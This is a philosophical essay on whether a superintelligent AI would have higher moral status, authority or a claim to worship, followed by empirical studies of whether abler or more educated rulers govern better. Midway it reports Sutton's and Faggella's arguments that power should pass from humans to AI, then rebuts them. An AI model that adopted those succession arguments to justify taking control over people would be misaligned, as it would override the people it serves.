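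Critics of this view point out that accountability comes in degrees. A family can expect a dog not to bite visitors, and can expect more of a four-year-old. A being much more reliable than adult humans might see them as we see the four-year-old. Buchanan can reply that people either can or can't reason with someone, and that this changes how they may treat her. If they can, they should persuade her where they might just move a dog out of the way. Being even better at reasoning doesn't seem to make another difference as important as that.

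Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, tries to show that post-persons are possible and even likely. He first distinguishes strong thresholds, above which no improvement in ability raises status, from weak ones, above which a moderate improvement makes no difference but a large enough one may. He illustrates weak thresholds with a language school that sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Two students in the intermediate class may differ a good deal in ability, but one who improved enough would still move up.

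A weak threshold would keep humans equal and leave room above them:

| View | Newton and an average adult | A human and a far superior mind |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Newton counts for somewhat more | The mind counts for far more |
| Strong threshold | Equal | Equal |
| Weak threshold | Equal | The mind may count for more |
| Equal weight for interests | Depends on what each has at stake | Depends on what each has at stake |

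Many philosophers think it is always wrong to sacrifice a person, so Agar next considers how anyone could have stronger protection than persons. He borrows an answer from McMahan. Most people would accept the deaths of a few nuclear plant workers if nothing else could stop a reactor from destroying a town. Persons' protection is therefore very strong but not absolute, and a post-person could have more of it. It might be wrong to sacrifice a post-person even to save enough people to justify sacrificing one of us.

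He also has an explanation for why nobody can describe what would make someone a post-person. If the difference is a way of reasoning, anyone who fully understood it could reason that way, at least badly, and would already be a post-person. Someone who understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem, for example, can work through the main steps of the proof, not just repeat that arithmetic is incomplete.

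This shows only that our failure to describe a higher status doesn't prove there isn't one. Agar argues by induction that there probably is. Rocks have no moral weight, sheep have some and persons have more. Practical reasoning could improve without limit, so he thinks it unlikely that the levels stop at ours.

But rocks have no mental ability at all, so they aren't an example of greater mental ability leading to higher status. That leaves only sheep and persons, and two cases are too few to establish a pattern. Other series of this kind stop. The law, for example, gives infants hardly any power over their own affairs, teenagers some and adults full control. People go on learning for decades after they turn 18, but nobody expects a fourth legal category above adulthood.

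Agar finally argues that if superior beings sincerely judged that they had a higher moral status than ours, we should accept their judgment. They would know more morally relevant facts than we do and reason about them better. He compares this with his own belief that 0.999 recurring equals 1, which still seems absurd to him. He believes it because better mathematicians do.

Anyone who remembers a little algebra can check that 0.999 recurring equals 1 without taking mathematicians' word for it. If x is 0.999 recurring, then ten times x is 9.999 recurring. Subtracting x leaves nine times x, which is exactly 9, so x is 1. Mathematicians have earned our trust partly by giving many arguments that other people can check. Agar's post-persons couldn't give us such an argument for their higher status, because by Agar's own account we couldn't understand what made it higher.

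The philosopher David Wasserman doubts that enhanced beings would be likely to reach such a judgement in good faith, or that we would have good reason to accept it. Agar treats morality as something like mathematics, where experts eventually find the answer. Wasserman thinks this is extreme even for someone who believes in moral truths. The philosopher Michael Smith, whom Agar cites, points only to a slow convergence of opinion on matters such as slavery, women's rights and democracy. In each of those cases, opinion moved towards treating more people as equals, which is poor evidence that better reasoners would discover a higher moral status.

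Good faith matters because the post-persons would be judging their own case. White slaveholders also sincerely believed in their superiority, and many of them were well educated. Humans have a similar bias, since it suits us to think that moral status rises to our level and no further. Nobody has yet given a good reason to think that a higher status exists, though the fact that it would be bad for us isn't evidence against it.

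Sparrow (2012) argues in *The Perils of Post-Persons* that higher moral status is easier to imagine than Agar allows. Beings that lived for hundreds of centuries, or felt pleasures we can't imagine, would have interests that we lack, and on some utilitarian views this could give them a higher status than ours. Buchanan's threshold for full moral status might also rise. Adults deny young children the full standing of persons although children can already reason a little. A being that lived for 100,000 years might similarly decide that humans can't hold a thought long enough to reason properly.

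Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, argues that enhancement could lower a being's moral status rather than raise it. Much of our vulnerability comes from having little control over our own minds, and enhanced beings might be able to control theirs directly. Someone who could switch off grief, for example, would need other people's protection less.

### Whether they could sacrifice us

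Agar thinks it would be wrong to create our superiors, because it might then be legitimate to harm us. He assumes that these post-persons would never abuse their power and would treat us exactly as we deserved. But humans think it acceptable to infect monkeys with diseases to find treatments for people. Post-persons might likewise be entitled to use humans in lethal experiments, and we would be especially suitable because our bodies would resemble theirs.

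This argument depends on why people may not use each other that way now. One explanation is that every person can reason and act on her own purposes, which would remain true even if superior beings arrived. Another is that persons happen to have the highest status of any existing beings. Agar prefers the second explanation, because higher beings seem to be allowed to sacrifice lower ones in every case we know, such as when we feed carrots to rabbits or use monkeys in medical research.

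Many people have believed in angels and thought them nobler than humans. If Agar's explanation from rank were right, those people should have thought that the wrongness of cutting up a healthy man depended on whether an angel could benefit from it. But the man's complaint that he has a life of his own and didn't agree to give it up doesn't depend on who else exists.

The Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas accepts that post-persons are possible but thinks creating them could still be right. Replying to Agar in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012), he points out a flaw in the comparison with monkeys. Monkeys may well be worse off because humans exist, but humans often mistreat them, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat us. The right comparison is with a world in which humans had only ever treated animals as morality allows. It isn't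 clear that animals there would be worse off than in a world without humans, since morality might require humans to compensate them.

Douglas adds that the benefits to post-persons might outweigh the harm to us. He imagines a world with all the present animals but no people, where an observer can decide whether to create people. They would make the other animals' lives worse but would often have rich and fulfilling lives themselves, and Douglas doesn't think it would clearly be wrong to create them. He also notes that some of us might become post-persons and be better off for it.

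This seems right as a reply to Agar, who considers only the perspective of those left behind. But the case would be different if the observer were one of the animals, or if the animals could understand the plan and object to it. People can understand and object to such a plan, and a decision to create their superiors would have to take account of what they said.

### What our treatment of animals commits us to

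A popular argument holds that we have already agreed to our own subjection by the way we treat animals. The philosopher John Harris, whom *Moral Vegetarianism, Part 10 of 13* (2009) quotes, imagines visitors from another planet who feel as superior to us as we feel to animals. He asks whether they would have the right to breed us, keep us and kill us for food. Harris meant this as an argument against eating meat, but it can also support the conclusion that a superintelligence may do as it likes with us. In that form it runs as follows:

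1. Humans may use animals for their own purposes.
2. What makes this permissible is that humans are much more intelligent than animals.
3. A superintelligence would be much more intelligent than humans.
4. So a superintelligence may use humans for its own purposes.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but only someone who accepts both the first and the second has to accept it. A vegetarian may reject the first, and she can simply answer the aliens that they are doing something wrong that she has always opposed.

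People who eat meat can deny that the gap in intelligence is what makes it permissible. *Moral Vegetarianism, Part 10 of 13* suggests that there may be a moral difference between humans and animals that doesn't exist between humans and intelligent aliens. A philosopher on AskPhilosophers makes a similar point about sloths in zoos, and suggests that being superior may matter less than belonging to a different moral category. For example, sloths can't understand a demand and give reasons for refusing it, but humans could, however intelligent the alien making the demand.

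This reply works only if the difference justifies how we treat animals, and it may not. A pig can suffer, and it is hard to see why its inability to argue should make that suffering unimportant. Anyone who relies on this difference also has to explain why it doesn't apply to human babies, who can't argue either. So Harris's argument is a serious challenge to people who eat meat, and many of them may have no good answer to it.

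Even so, it wouldn't give the aliens any rights. If humans have no excuse for the way they treat pigs, the aliens would have no excuse for treating humans the same way. A burglar whose own house is robbed may be a hypocrite if he complains, but the thief still has to give everything back.

Philosophy Now's *Why An Alien Invasion Is No Argument For Animal Rights* calls the alien comparison "something of a cheat" and says that if the aliens treated us only as well as many vegans treat animals, we would still be in serious trouble. Vegans drive cars and eat crops grown on land where wild animals once lived. A superior being could do us a great deal of damage without wanting to harm us or thinking it had a right to.

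Sparrow thinks this is the main lesson of how we have treated animals. We cause them enormous suffering even though we know they can suffer, and they include apes that have as good a claim to be persons as some humans do. He fears that people assert their higher status partly by showing that they are allowed to mistreat animals. Our treatment of animals is a good reason to fear a being that might treat us the same way, but it doesn't show that the being would be justified.

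### Higher status without a right to command

If a superintelligence had higher moral status than we do, its interests would weigh more than ours when they conflicted, and we might have to rescue it first. But its higher status wouldn't require us to obey it. Many people would save a child from a burning house before a ninety-year-old man, but that doesn't give the child the right to give him orders. A police officer directing traffic has the right to give drivers orders, even though her life counts for no more than theirs.

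An argument from higher status to authority needs a further premise, such as that lower beings exist to serve higher ones. Aristotle held something like this about plants, animals and humans, but few people who now believe humans are superior would defend it even for animals.

There is also a reason to reject that premise for any being that can run its own life. Christiano traces it to the late scholastic philosophers, who argued that rational beings are not made merely for each other's use. John Locke similarly held that people are not naturally subordinate to one another. This argument doesn't depend on comparing people's abilities, so a woman who can decide how to live keeps her claim not to be treated as a tool even if someone else is better at deciding.

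Christiano allows one exception. If a lifeboat could carry only one of two people, and pushing either out would mean using that person as a mere means, greater rational capacity might count in favour of the person who had it. A superintelligence could argue on these grounds that it should be the one saved, but it would need a different argument to show that it should have authority over others.

If Agar were right that post-persons would sometimes be justified in sacrificing us, a person might even have a duty not to resist, as a passenger might have a duty to give up his place so that others can live. But this duty would come from what the post-persons stood to lose. It would end when the emergency did, and it wouldn't require him to follow their advice about his job or religion.

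The political theorists Daniel Bell and Wang Pei hold that people may subordinate and exploit animals for human ends so long as they aren't cruel. Ebert, Giroux and colleagues (2022) criticise this position in *Is Daniel a Monster?* If the same rule applied to a superintelligence and humans, the superintelligence would be allowed to keep us as workers as long as it was gentle. It would then be like the kind master in Pettit's account of domination, whose gentleness gives his slave no duty to stay.

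### Whether humanity should make way for a successor

Some writers go further than Agar's idea of post-persons and think that humans should eventually hand the future over to their superiors. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's children and thought that people should bow out once they had nothing more to contribute. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, took up the idea in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*. He told his audience to prepare for the succession from humans to AI and not to fear it.

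Sutton gave his reasons in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that no single body speaks for humanity and can impose its view on everyone, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power over time. He concluded that power will pass to AI, or to humans enhanced by it. He thinks people can choose to see these beings as their offspring and take pride in them, or to see them as strangers and be horrified.

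Each of Sutton's steps is a prediction, and even if all of them came true, it wouldn't follow that anyone should welcome the result. Spain's conquest of Mexico might have been hard to prevent once its ships could cross the Atlantic, but that didn't give Cortés a claim on anyone's loyalty. Sutton needs the comparison with children to show that people should welcome the result. Parents can be glad when their children surpass them, but they usually expect to keep their house and savings, and they would not be glad if the children took both and left them to starve.

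Daniel Faggella, who runs the AI research firm Emerj, makes more of a moral argument. His essay *A Worthy Successor* describes a mind so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly choose it over humanity to govern and to decide the future of life. He thinks creating such a mind should be the ultimate aim of AI research. To qualify, a powerful machine would have to be conscious and keep expanding what life can do. He has also warned against racing to build AI before anyone knows how to meet these conditions.

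Nick Bostrom raised the worry about consciousness in *Superintelligence* (2014) by imagining a future full of technological marvels in which nobody has any experiences. He compared it to a Disneyland with no children. Faggella's condition answers this objection in principle, but nobody can reliably test whether a machine is conscious. A machine trained on human writing could describe joy very well without feeling any.

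Uncertainty about whether a successor is conscious is especially dangerous if its value has no upper limit. Suppose someone thinks a conscious successor's future would be worth a thousand times as much as humanity's. Even with a 1% chance that the successor was conscious, its future would have ten times the expected value of ours. Anyone who maximised expected value would hand over the planet, despite a 99% chance of leaving it without any conscious experience. This is a good reason to distrust the calculation, even for people who think the successor could be worth more than humanity.

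Bernard Williams objected to the impartial point of view itself. In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, he imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. If a human philosopher agreed with them, Williams thought we could reasonably ask him which side he was on. Williams's critics have compared this to the loyalty that racists demand. But a racist demands that other people be worse off than they have any reason to accept, while people who refuse to be replaced are only defending what they already have. They can do so without thinking that the aliens matter less.

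Sparrow is astonished that some scientists and philosophers look forward to humanity's obsolescence as something "that could only be celebrated and not feared". He criticises most harshly those who don't consider how the successors might treat us. Faggella does consider this, but he also needs to explain why a better successor should replace us when it could live alongside us. A family isn't entitled to its neighbours' house because its children are happier. The wonderful life a worthy mind would have may be a reason to create it, as Douglas argues, but not to put it in charge of the people who are already here.

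### Esteem, respect and worship

Someone could reject all of this and still feel that a vastly superior mind deserved some special attitude. Stephen Darwall's 1977 article *Two Kinds of Respect* distinguishes two attitudes that people often confuse. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's excellence, and it varies with the degree of that excellence. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to what someone is when deciding how to act. Everyone owes it to any person simply because she is a person, and it doesn't increase if she wins a Nobel Prize.

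Neither esteem nor recognition respect for a superintelligence includes submission to it. A superintelligence could earn a great deal of esteem, and mathematicians might study its proofs with delight for centuries. If it were a person in the relevant sense, people would also owe it recognition respect, and it would be wrong to lie to it or switch it off for fun. It would owe them the same respect.

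Reverence goes further, and its clearest form is worship. Religious believers usually think that people have a duty to worship God, and some of their reasons might also apply to a superintelligence. In *The Grounds of Worship* (2006), the philosophers Tim Bayne and Yujin Nagasawa found a problem with every reason they considered. They suggested that this might even count against God's existence, since most believers think that if there is a God, people must have a duty to worship God.

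God's greatness is one possible ground for worship. In the Christian tradition, God is perfect in knowledge, power and goodness. A superintelligence would have only one of these qualities to any great extent, and even that one imperfectly. It also isn't obvious why greatness should call for worship rather than admiration. If worship were due in proportion to ability, people would owe a little to anyone with a skill, such as a good chess player.

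Another reason given for worshipping God is that he created us and gave us everything we have. This reason wouldn't apply to a superintelligence, because humans would have created it. If creating a being entitled the creator to its worship, the superintelligence would have to worship its engineers. It might later give people great benefits, such as cures for cancer, and they should then be grateful. But people were grateful to Jonas Salk for the polio vaccine without worshipping him.

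Goodness is a more promising ground for reverence, since it is easier to revere a saint than a genius. But intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims, and a being that deserved reverence for its goodness would deserve it just as much if it were less intelligent. Some believers instead base their reverence on God's holiness, which they regard as unlike any human quality, but being good at solving problems doesn't make a mind holy.

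The best argument for revering intelligence may come from the tradition that Christiano describes, in which reason gives its possessor a worth that deserves "respect and even awe", since a mind with much more reason might then deserve much more awe. But philosophers in this tradition were explaining the dignity of every human being. Kant, the best known of them, felt awe at the moral law within himself and thought that this law was equally present in everyone. If reason deserves awe wherever it occurs, people would have grounds to feel awe for each other rather than to revere the most intelligent above everyone else.

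James Rachels argued in 1971 that no being could deserve worship, because a worshipper promises to obey without reservation, whereas a moral person must always judge for herself whether an act is right. Believers can answer that obeying a perfectly good God is safe, because he would never command anything wrong. That answer may work for God, but not for a machine whose goodness nobody can verify. Anyone who worshipped such a machine in Rachels's sense would be promising to do wrong if it told her to.

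### Way of the Future

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had helped start Google's self-driving car project, registered a church called Way of the Future in California in 2015. According to its founding documents, its purpose was to develop and promote a godhead based on artificial intelligence, and to improve society through understanding and worshipping it. In 2017 the American tax authorities recognised the church as a tax-exempt religious organisation.

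Levandowski told Wired that year that he couldn't see what else to call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human but a god, though he didn't expect it to cause lightning or hurricanes. On this view, intelligence alone is enough to make something a god, even if it isn't good or holy and hasn't created anything. Someone could use "god" to mean only a very intelligent being, but he would still have to show that such a being deserved worship.

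The church's website also described a peaceful transition in which people would come to share control of the planet with machines. The church proposed to keep track of who had helped, because the machines might one day want to know who their friends were. Levandowski told Wired that he hoped the machine would see humans as beloved elders and take care of them, and he also asked whether people would rather be its pets or its livestock.

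It might be sensible to stay on good terms with the machine if it were going to have that much power, but that wouldn't show that it deserves reverence. People have the same reason to flatter a warlord, whether or not he deserves it. Keeping a list of supporters also assumes that the future god would reward loyalty and perhaps punish its absence. Such a being would have a worse claim to reverence than one that treated everyone fairly, whether or not they had joined its church.

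Way of the Future never held regular services. Levandowski closed it at the end of 2020 and gave its funds, about $175,000, to the legal defence fund of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation. He told Bloomberg in 2023 that he was reviving the church to help people form a spiritual connection with AI.

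## What studies of rulers' ability and education have found

Plato expected a city to do better if its ablest people governed it. Whether able rulers govern better is partly a question of fact, and people have argued about it for two centuries. Thomas Carlyle claimed in 1841 that the history of the world was the biography of great men. Tolstoy thought that wider forces determined in advance everything leaders did.

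Success affects how people judge rulers' ability, so looking at successful rulers won't show whether ability helped them succeed. A historian who knows that a country won its wars may conclude that its king was clever. Prosperous countries may also find it easier to attract able leaders. Researchers can't run the ideal test, which would assign rulers of different ability to countries at random, but several teams have looked for events that came close to random assignment.

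### Inbred kings

The strongest evidence comes from the marriages of European royal families. In *History's Masters*, the economists Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) studied 339 monarchs who ruled 13 states between the 10th and 18th centuries. They took their measure of ability from Frederick Adams Woods, who taught biology at MIT and published his work on monarchs in 1913. Woods read histories and reference works, and graded the mental ability of 123 of these rulers as high, 128 as low and 88 as in between.

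Woods also graded how each state fared during the reign, based on its finances, armed forces, trade, farming, law and order, political liberty and the general condition of its people. His grades for kings and states have a correlation of about 0.6, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But he gave both grades himself, so he may have rated a king more highly because his country was doing well.

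Ottinger and Voigtländer needed differences in rulers' ability that were unrelated to how their states were doing. Royal families had married their own relatives for centuries. Children of related parents are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene, which on average lowers their mental ability. The throne usually went to the eldest son whatever he was like, and the families did not know that marrying relatives was harmful. Inbreeding therefore gave some countries less able kings more or less at random.

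Carlos II of Spain, who died in 1700, was heavily inbred. Geneticists measure inbreeding by the chance that a person's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. This chance is 6.25% for the child of first cousins, 12.5% for the child of an uncle and niece, and 25% for the child of a brother and sister. Carlos's parents were uncle and niece, but so many of their ancestors had also married relatives that his was just over 25%. He did not talk until he was four or walk until he was eight, and Spain declined under his rule.

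Carlos III came to the Spanish throne in 1759 with a figure of only 3.9%. Woods described him as "not brilliant" but well balanced, and Spain flourished.

Comparing two kings proves very little, since much else had changed in Spain by 1759. Ottinger and Voigtländer made the same kind of comparison between rulers of the same state, across 238 reigns for which they had family trees. They measured differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely a set of figures is spread. For ability, one standard deviation is slightly less than one step on Woods's scale, such as the step from incapable to in between.

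Rulers who were one standard deviation more inbred scored 0.31 standard deviations lower on ability, and their states scored 0.25 standard deviations lower on performance. If inbreeding harmed states only by making their rulers less able, then a ruler one standard deviation abler improved the state's performance by about 0.8 standard deviations (0.25 divided by 0.31). By the same method, such a ruler increased the state's territory by 16% and its urban population by 14% over the reign.

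The calculation depends on that condition, which would fail if kings tended to marry their cousins when their states were in trouble. More inbred sons would then inherit weaker states, so inbreeding would be linked to poor state performance even if the sons' ability made no difference. To deal with this, Ottinger and Voigtländer repeated the analysis using only the hidden part of inbreeding, which came from marriages in the grandparents' generation and earlier. For Carlos II, that was about half of the total. The effect of ability on state performance was still about 0.8, and the effects on territory and urban population were slightly larger than before.

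The two economists estimated that about three-quarters of the harm that rulers' inbreeding did to states came through mental ability, and much less through traits such as emotional stability. They found no sign that a ruler's height, strength or length of life played a part. They warned that their estimated shares are rough, because any measure of a dead king's character contains errors.

### Weak points in the royal evidence

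Woods's grades may be biased, because he was a Social Darwinist who believed that intermarriage among successful dynasties produced better kings. But this belief should have led him to grade inbred rulers too generously, which would have hidden the effect that Ottinger and Voigtländer found. Ottinger and Voigtländer also regraded the rulers and got similar results.

The figures for territory, urban population and family trees come from other sources, so the finding that inbred rulers lost land doesn't depend on Woods's grades. The grades matter only for the claim that these rulers lost land because they were less intelligent. Woods relied on older histories, which could still make that claim wrong. If a sickly king lost a war because he couldn't lead his army, and chroniclers then called him a fool, the analysis would wrongly attribute the defeat to low intelligence rather than illness.

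A more serious limitation is that the harm came mainly from the most inbred 30% of rulers, so the study is better evidence of the damage done by impaired kings than of the benefits of brilliant ones. The main results held when the researchers left out everyone as inbred as the child of an uncle and niece, so they don't depend only on a few extreme cases like Carlos II. But Woods's three grades can't separate a sensible king from a genius. A country that replaced an incapable ruler with a competent one probably gained a lot, but it is much less clear how much more it would have gained from a ruler as intelligent as Newton.

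A state that grew was also not necessarily just. Austria's territory increased by 7% under Maria Theresa because she took more land from Poland than she lost to Prussia. This counts as a success in the figures, but the Poles had no say in it. Ottinger and Voigtländer calculate that if Spain's rulers between 1500 and 1790 had been as little inbred as Prussia's, its territory in Europe would have grown by 58% instead of shrinking by 7%, mostly onto land where other people were living.

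Able rulers tended to improve law and order, public finances, trade and living conditions for their own subjects. In six states with usable figures, one standard deviation more ability added about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth in income per person, which was about as much as incomes normally grew. These income figures are rough because economists reconstructed them from scattered records.

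Able rulers also fought fewer foreign wars and won more of their battles. But their cities did not grow faster than those of other rulers, and most of the increase in urban population came from taking over existing towns. Choosing winnable wars takes intelligence, but that intelligence doesn't give a ruler a right to the towns taken over.

### Kings who had to answer to parliaments

The benefits of a ruler's ability largely disappeared when other people could stop the ruler. Ottinger and Voigtländer scored the limits on each ruler's power from 1 to 7, using the years before the reign so that the ruler's own conduct couldn't affect the score. England's score fell from 5 to 1 when Charles I dissolved parliament in 1629 and began raising money without it, and rose again once parliament won the right to meet without the king calling it.

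Where rulers faced few limits on their power, one standard deviation more ability increased territory by about 14% and urban population by about 16%. Where they faced substantial limits, the estimated effect was slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Before 1600, the link between a monarch's ability and the country's fortunes was about as strong in England as in France or Spain, but it vanished in England afterwards. *Do Leaders Matter?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an earlier version of the research, adds that the link was strongest in Prussia, where few institutions could restrain the king.

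This result is less secure than the main one. It rests on only 206 reigns, and inbreeding only weakly predicted differences in ability among the constrained rulers. In a simpler comparison that ignores inbreeding, the effect of ability on territory disappears under constraints, but the effect on urban population does not. The two economists did get the same result when they measured constraints by how often parliaments met. The evidence that constraints weakened the effect of ability is fairly good for territory and more doubtful for urban population.

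If the result is right, a parliament that can stop a foolish king from ruining the country can also stop a clever one from improving it. It would have been reasonable for most subjects to accept limits on clever kings in exchange for protection from foolish ones, since Woods found slightly more incapable rulers than capable ones, and nobody could choose which they got. Urban population grew by roughly a fifth more per reign under constrained rulers than under unconstrained rulers of the same ability. This doesn't prove that parliaments caused the growth, because growing towns may have helped to create strong parliaments.

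The best evidence that able rulers help comes from rulers whom hardly anyone could stop. Getting the full benefit of an able ruler would require giving him the kind of power that made Carlos II so harmful to Spain.

### Whether educated leaders do better

Modern leaders seldom publish the results of intelligence tests, so many researchers have studied their education instead, which is an imperfect substitute. People need some intelligence to get a degree, but they usually also need money, a decent school nearby and parents who can spare them from work. Graduates may also differ from others because of what they learned at university rather than how intelligent they are.

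Simply comparing countries with more and less educated leaders would be misleading. In *Do democracies select more educated leaders?*, Besley and Reynal-Querol examined more than 1,400 leaders who held office between 1848 and 2004 and found that democracies were about 20% more likely to choose highly educated ones. A country with an educated leader may therefore do better because it is a democracy.

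Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2011), in *Do Educated Leaders Matter?*, reduced this problem by looking at leaders who died naturally or became terminally ill in office. Elections and coups often follow bad years, but a heart attack can come at any time, so if growth changes after such a death, the change of leader is a likely reason. They used data on more than 1,000 leaders from 1875 to 2004 and concluded that growth was higher under more educated leaders. Growth fell particularly sharply when natural death or terminal illness ended an educated leader's time in office.

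These leaders left office at random times, but their education and their successors were not random. An educated leader may also have had better advisers, and the country would then have lost both. Growth is also a noisy measure. The economists William Easterly and Steven Pennings, whose work appears in *Our Research*, an index from New York University's Development Research Institute, found that average growth during a leader's time in office is mostly a poor guide to what the leader contributed. Judging any single leader by growth is therefore risky, though an average over many sudden deaths can still be informative.

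By contrast, *What Good Is a College Degree?* (2016), by the political scientists Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu, compared graduates with other leaders in national governments, the United States Congress and Brazilian towns, and found no advantage for graduates. They did not govern more prosperous countries, pass more bills or do better in elections, and they were no less likely to be corrupt. On most of these measures they did about as well as other politicians, and on some they did worse.

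Other researchers have studied close elections between graduates and non-graduates. If the result is 50.1% to 49.9%, a little rain in one part of town could have changed the winner. Towns where the graduate barely won should therefore resemble towns where the graduate barely lost, except in who governs them. *The Effects of Educated Leaders on Policy and Politics* (Bastos and Sánchez, 2023) applies this method to Brazilian mayors, and *Do Educated Leaders Affect Economic Development?* (2022) applies it to members of India's state assemblies.

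Pelzl and Poelhekke, in *Electing Educated Leaders During Democratization*, used a different method for Indonesia. Its districts became democratic in different years, for reasons that had nothing to do with local factories. The authors followed jobs in those factories before and after the change, and compared districts that elected graduates with districts that didn't. The results of all five studies are hard to reconcile:

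| Leaders studied | Design | Measure of performance | Result for more educated leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| National leaders, 1875–2004 | Natural death or terminal illness in office | Economic growth | Higher growth |
| National leaders, US Congress, Brazilian mayors | Several comparisons of graduates with others | Prosperity, bills passed, election results, corruption | The same or worse |
| Brazilian mayors, 2000–2008 | Close elections | Schooling, health, local growth | No better overall, with lower growth and more diarrhoea among young children |
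| Indian state legislators | Close elections | Growth in the brightness of lights at night | About 3 percentage points faster |
| Indonesian mayors | Districts that became democratic in different years | Factory jobs | No change, against a 5% fall under non-graduates |

### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation may be that close elections compare two capable people who acquired their skills in different places, rather than a clever candidate and a dull one. Bastos and Sánchez point out that if voters like two candidates equally, the one without a degree probably has something else to offer. She might have run a dairy cooperative for twenty years. It would then be no surprise if the two governed about equally well.

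This argument is good, so the Brazilian results don't show that intelligence is useless to a mayor. The Indonesian study compared graduate mayors with all the others, so the graduates may also have been richer, more honest or better connected. Factory jobs had followed similar trends in both groups of districts before democracy, which is reassuring. But voters who chose a graduate may have differed from those who didn't in ways that mattered only once they could vote.

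The argument can't explain India, where graduates did better even in close elections. Part of that result may come from how success was measured. Where good local figures are lacking, researchers often estimate economic activity from satellite images of lights at night. The Indian graduates improved roads and electricity supply, but not public services overall. A district with more reliable electricity will look brighter from space even if its people earn no more than before. *Do Educated Leaders Affect Economic Development?* also reports that a leader's education mattered less than other traits studied in India, such as gender or a criminal record.

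The jobs also differed. A Brazilian mayor is responsible for primary schools, clinics and local roads, and has only four years before the next election. Graduate mayors spent a larger share of the budget on planning and a smaller share on transport. Some evidence also suggests that schools under them had smaller classes and more teachers who had finished secondary school. A child who started school in a smaller class might benefit for decades, but almost none of that benefit would appear by the end of the mayor's term.

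Results among graduate mayors in Brazil also differed by political leaning. Left-wing graduates got better results in education than left-wing mayors without degrees, but worse results in children's health. Right-wing graduates reduced malnutrition among young children. Dividing data into many groups will produce some differences by chance, so these findings need confirmation. Still, we would expect them if education made mayors better at pursuing their own priorities without determining what those priorities were.

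The effect of politicians' education may also depend on the country and level of government. Bastos and Sánchez cite research showing that educated legislators in India improved schooling only in the more developed states. They also cite a study of Finland in which politicians with degrees spent more on public services without endangering public finances. A degree may help most where officials can carry out a good plan.

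Taken together, the education studies don't support a general rule that more educated leaders govern better. None of them measured intelligence, so they don't show whether more intelligent leaders govern better.

### How Simonton estimated the presidents' intelligence

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tried to measure intelligence more directly. In 2006 he published IQ estimates for 42 American presidents, from George Washington to George W. Bush. Most of them had died before intelligence tests existed. Simonton (2006), in *Presidential IQ, Openness, Intellectual Brilliance, and Leadership*, combined three older sources:

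- **Childhood records.** In 1926 the psychologist Catharine Cox estimated the IQs of 301 famous people from what they could do at various ages. A boy of eight who did what most children manage at twelve would have an IQ of 150, because IQ then meant mental age divided by actual age, times 100. Only eight of her subjects were presidents.
- **Adjectives.** Simonton's team took descriptions of 39 presidents from biographies and removed anything that identified them. Judges then chose adjectives that fitted each description. Simonton combined words such as "curious", "inventive" and "insightful" into a score that he called Intellectual Brilliance.
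- **Questionnaires.** Experts on particular presidents answered questions about their personalities. This gave scores for 32 presidents on openness to experience, a trait that tends to go with intelligence.

The three measures agreed closely where they overlapped, so Simonton estimated a president's missing scores from the scores he had. These estimates included IQs for all 34 presidents whom Cox had not studied.

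The estimates are less precise than they look. Cox had made estimates for two periods of each person's life, with and without a correction for sparse records, so Simonton produced four for each president. For George W. Bush they run from 111 to about 139. About one person in four would score above 111, but fewer than one in a hundred above 139. Bush's estimates rest entirely on his openness score, which was the lowest possible, and such estimates could easily be wrong for a clever man with narrow interests.

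By these estimates, John Quincy Adams was the most intelligent president, and Ulysses Grant came last on three of the four scales. Wilson Quarterly's *Smart and Smarter* notes that Adams lost office after one term, while Grant had won the Civil War.

Simonton then compared the scores with historians' and political scientists' ratings of each president. *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance* (Simonton, 2018), a later review, reports a correlation of 0.56 between Intellectual Brilliance and these ratings for the 39 presidents up to Ronald Reagan. Differences in brilliance can account for about a third of the differences in the ratings. None of the other 13 traits he derived from the adjectives was linked to the ratings.

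This is a strong result for so few people, but Intellectual Brilliance measures more than intelligence. The score gives more weight to "wide interests" and "artistic" than to "intelligent", and it also includes "wise" and "idealistic". A president could be excellent at working out how to achieve his goals without being wise or idealistic. When Simonton compared the three measures, brilliance predicted the ratings best, and IQ and openness added nothing to the prediction. He concluded that intelligence in the usual sense is too narrow to predict how well a president will lead.

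The experts' ratings are also opinions about performance, and fame may affect them. Simonton found that six facts about a president could account for 82% of the differences in the ratings: brilliance, years in office, years of leading the country in war, being a war hero, scandals in the administration and assassination. Being assassinated probably did not make anyone a better president, but Lincoln's murder may have made historians think more highly of him. It may also have led biographers to describe him as wise, and their admiration would remain in the descriptions even after his name was removed.

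When experts rated presidents separately on character and integrity, those scores were not strongly related to greatness. Simonton remarks that some great presidents, such as Woodrow Wilson, were not great persons.

He had found something similar in an earlier study of 342 European monarchs, which also built on Woods's work. More intelligent monarchs got much higher marks for leadership, with a correlation of 0.67, but only slightly higher marks for morality, at 0.23. The raters knew whom they were judging, and people who admire a king's mind may think better of his morals too, so even the correlation of 0.23 may be too high.

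### When more intelligence lowers a leader's ratings

People may also underrate leaders who are much more intelligent than they are. Simonton suggested decades ago that followers may find a brilliant leader hard to understand and relate to, and that his solutions may be harder to carry out. If so, the leaders with the best ratings would be somewhat more intelligent than the group, but not too much more.

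For *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2017), John Antonakis, Robert House and Simonton gave an intelligence test to 379 managers in private companies and asked people who worked with them to rate how they led. The ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120, not far above the managers' average of about 111, and then began to fall.

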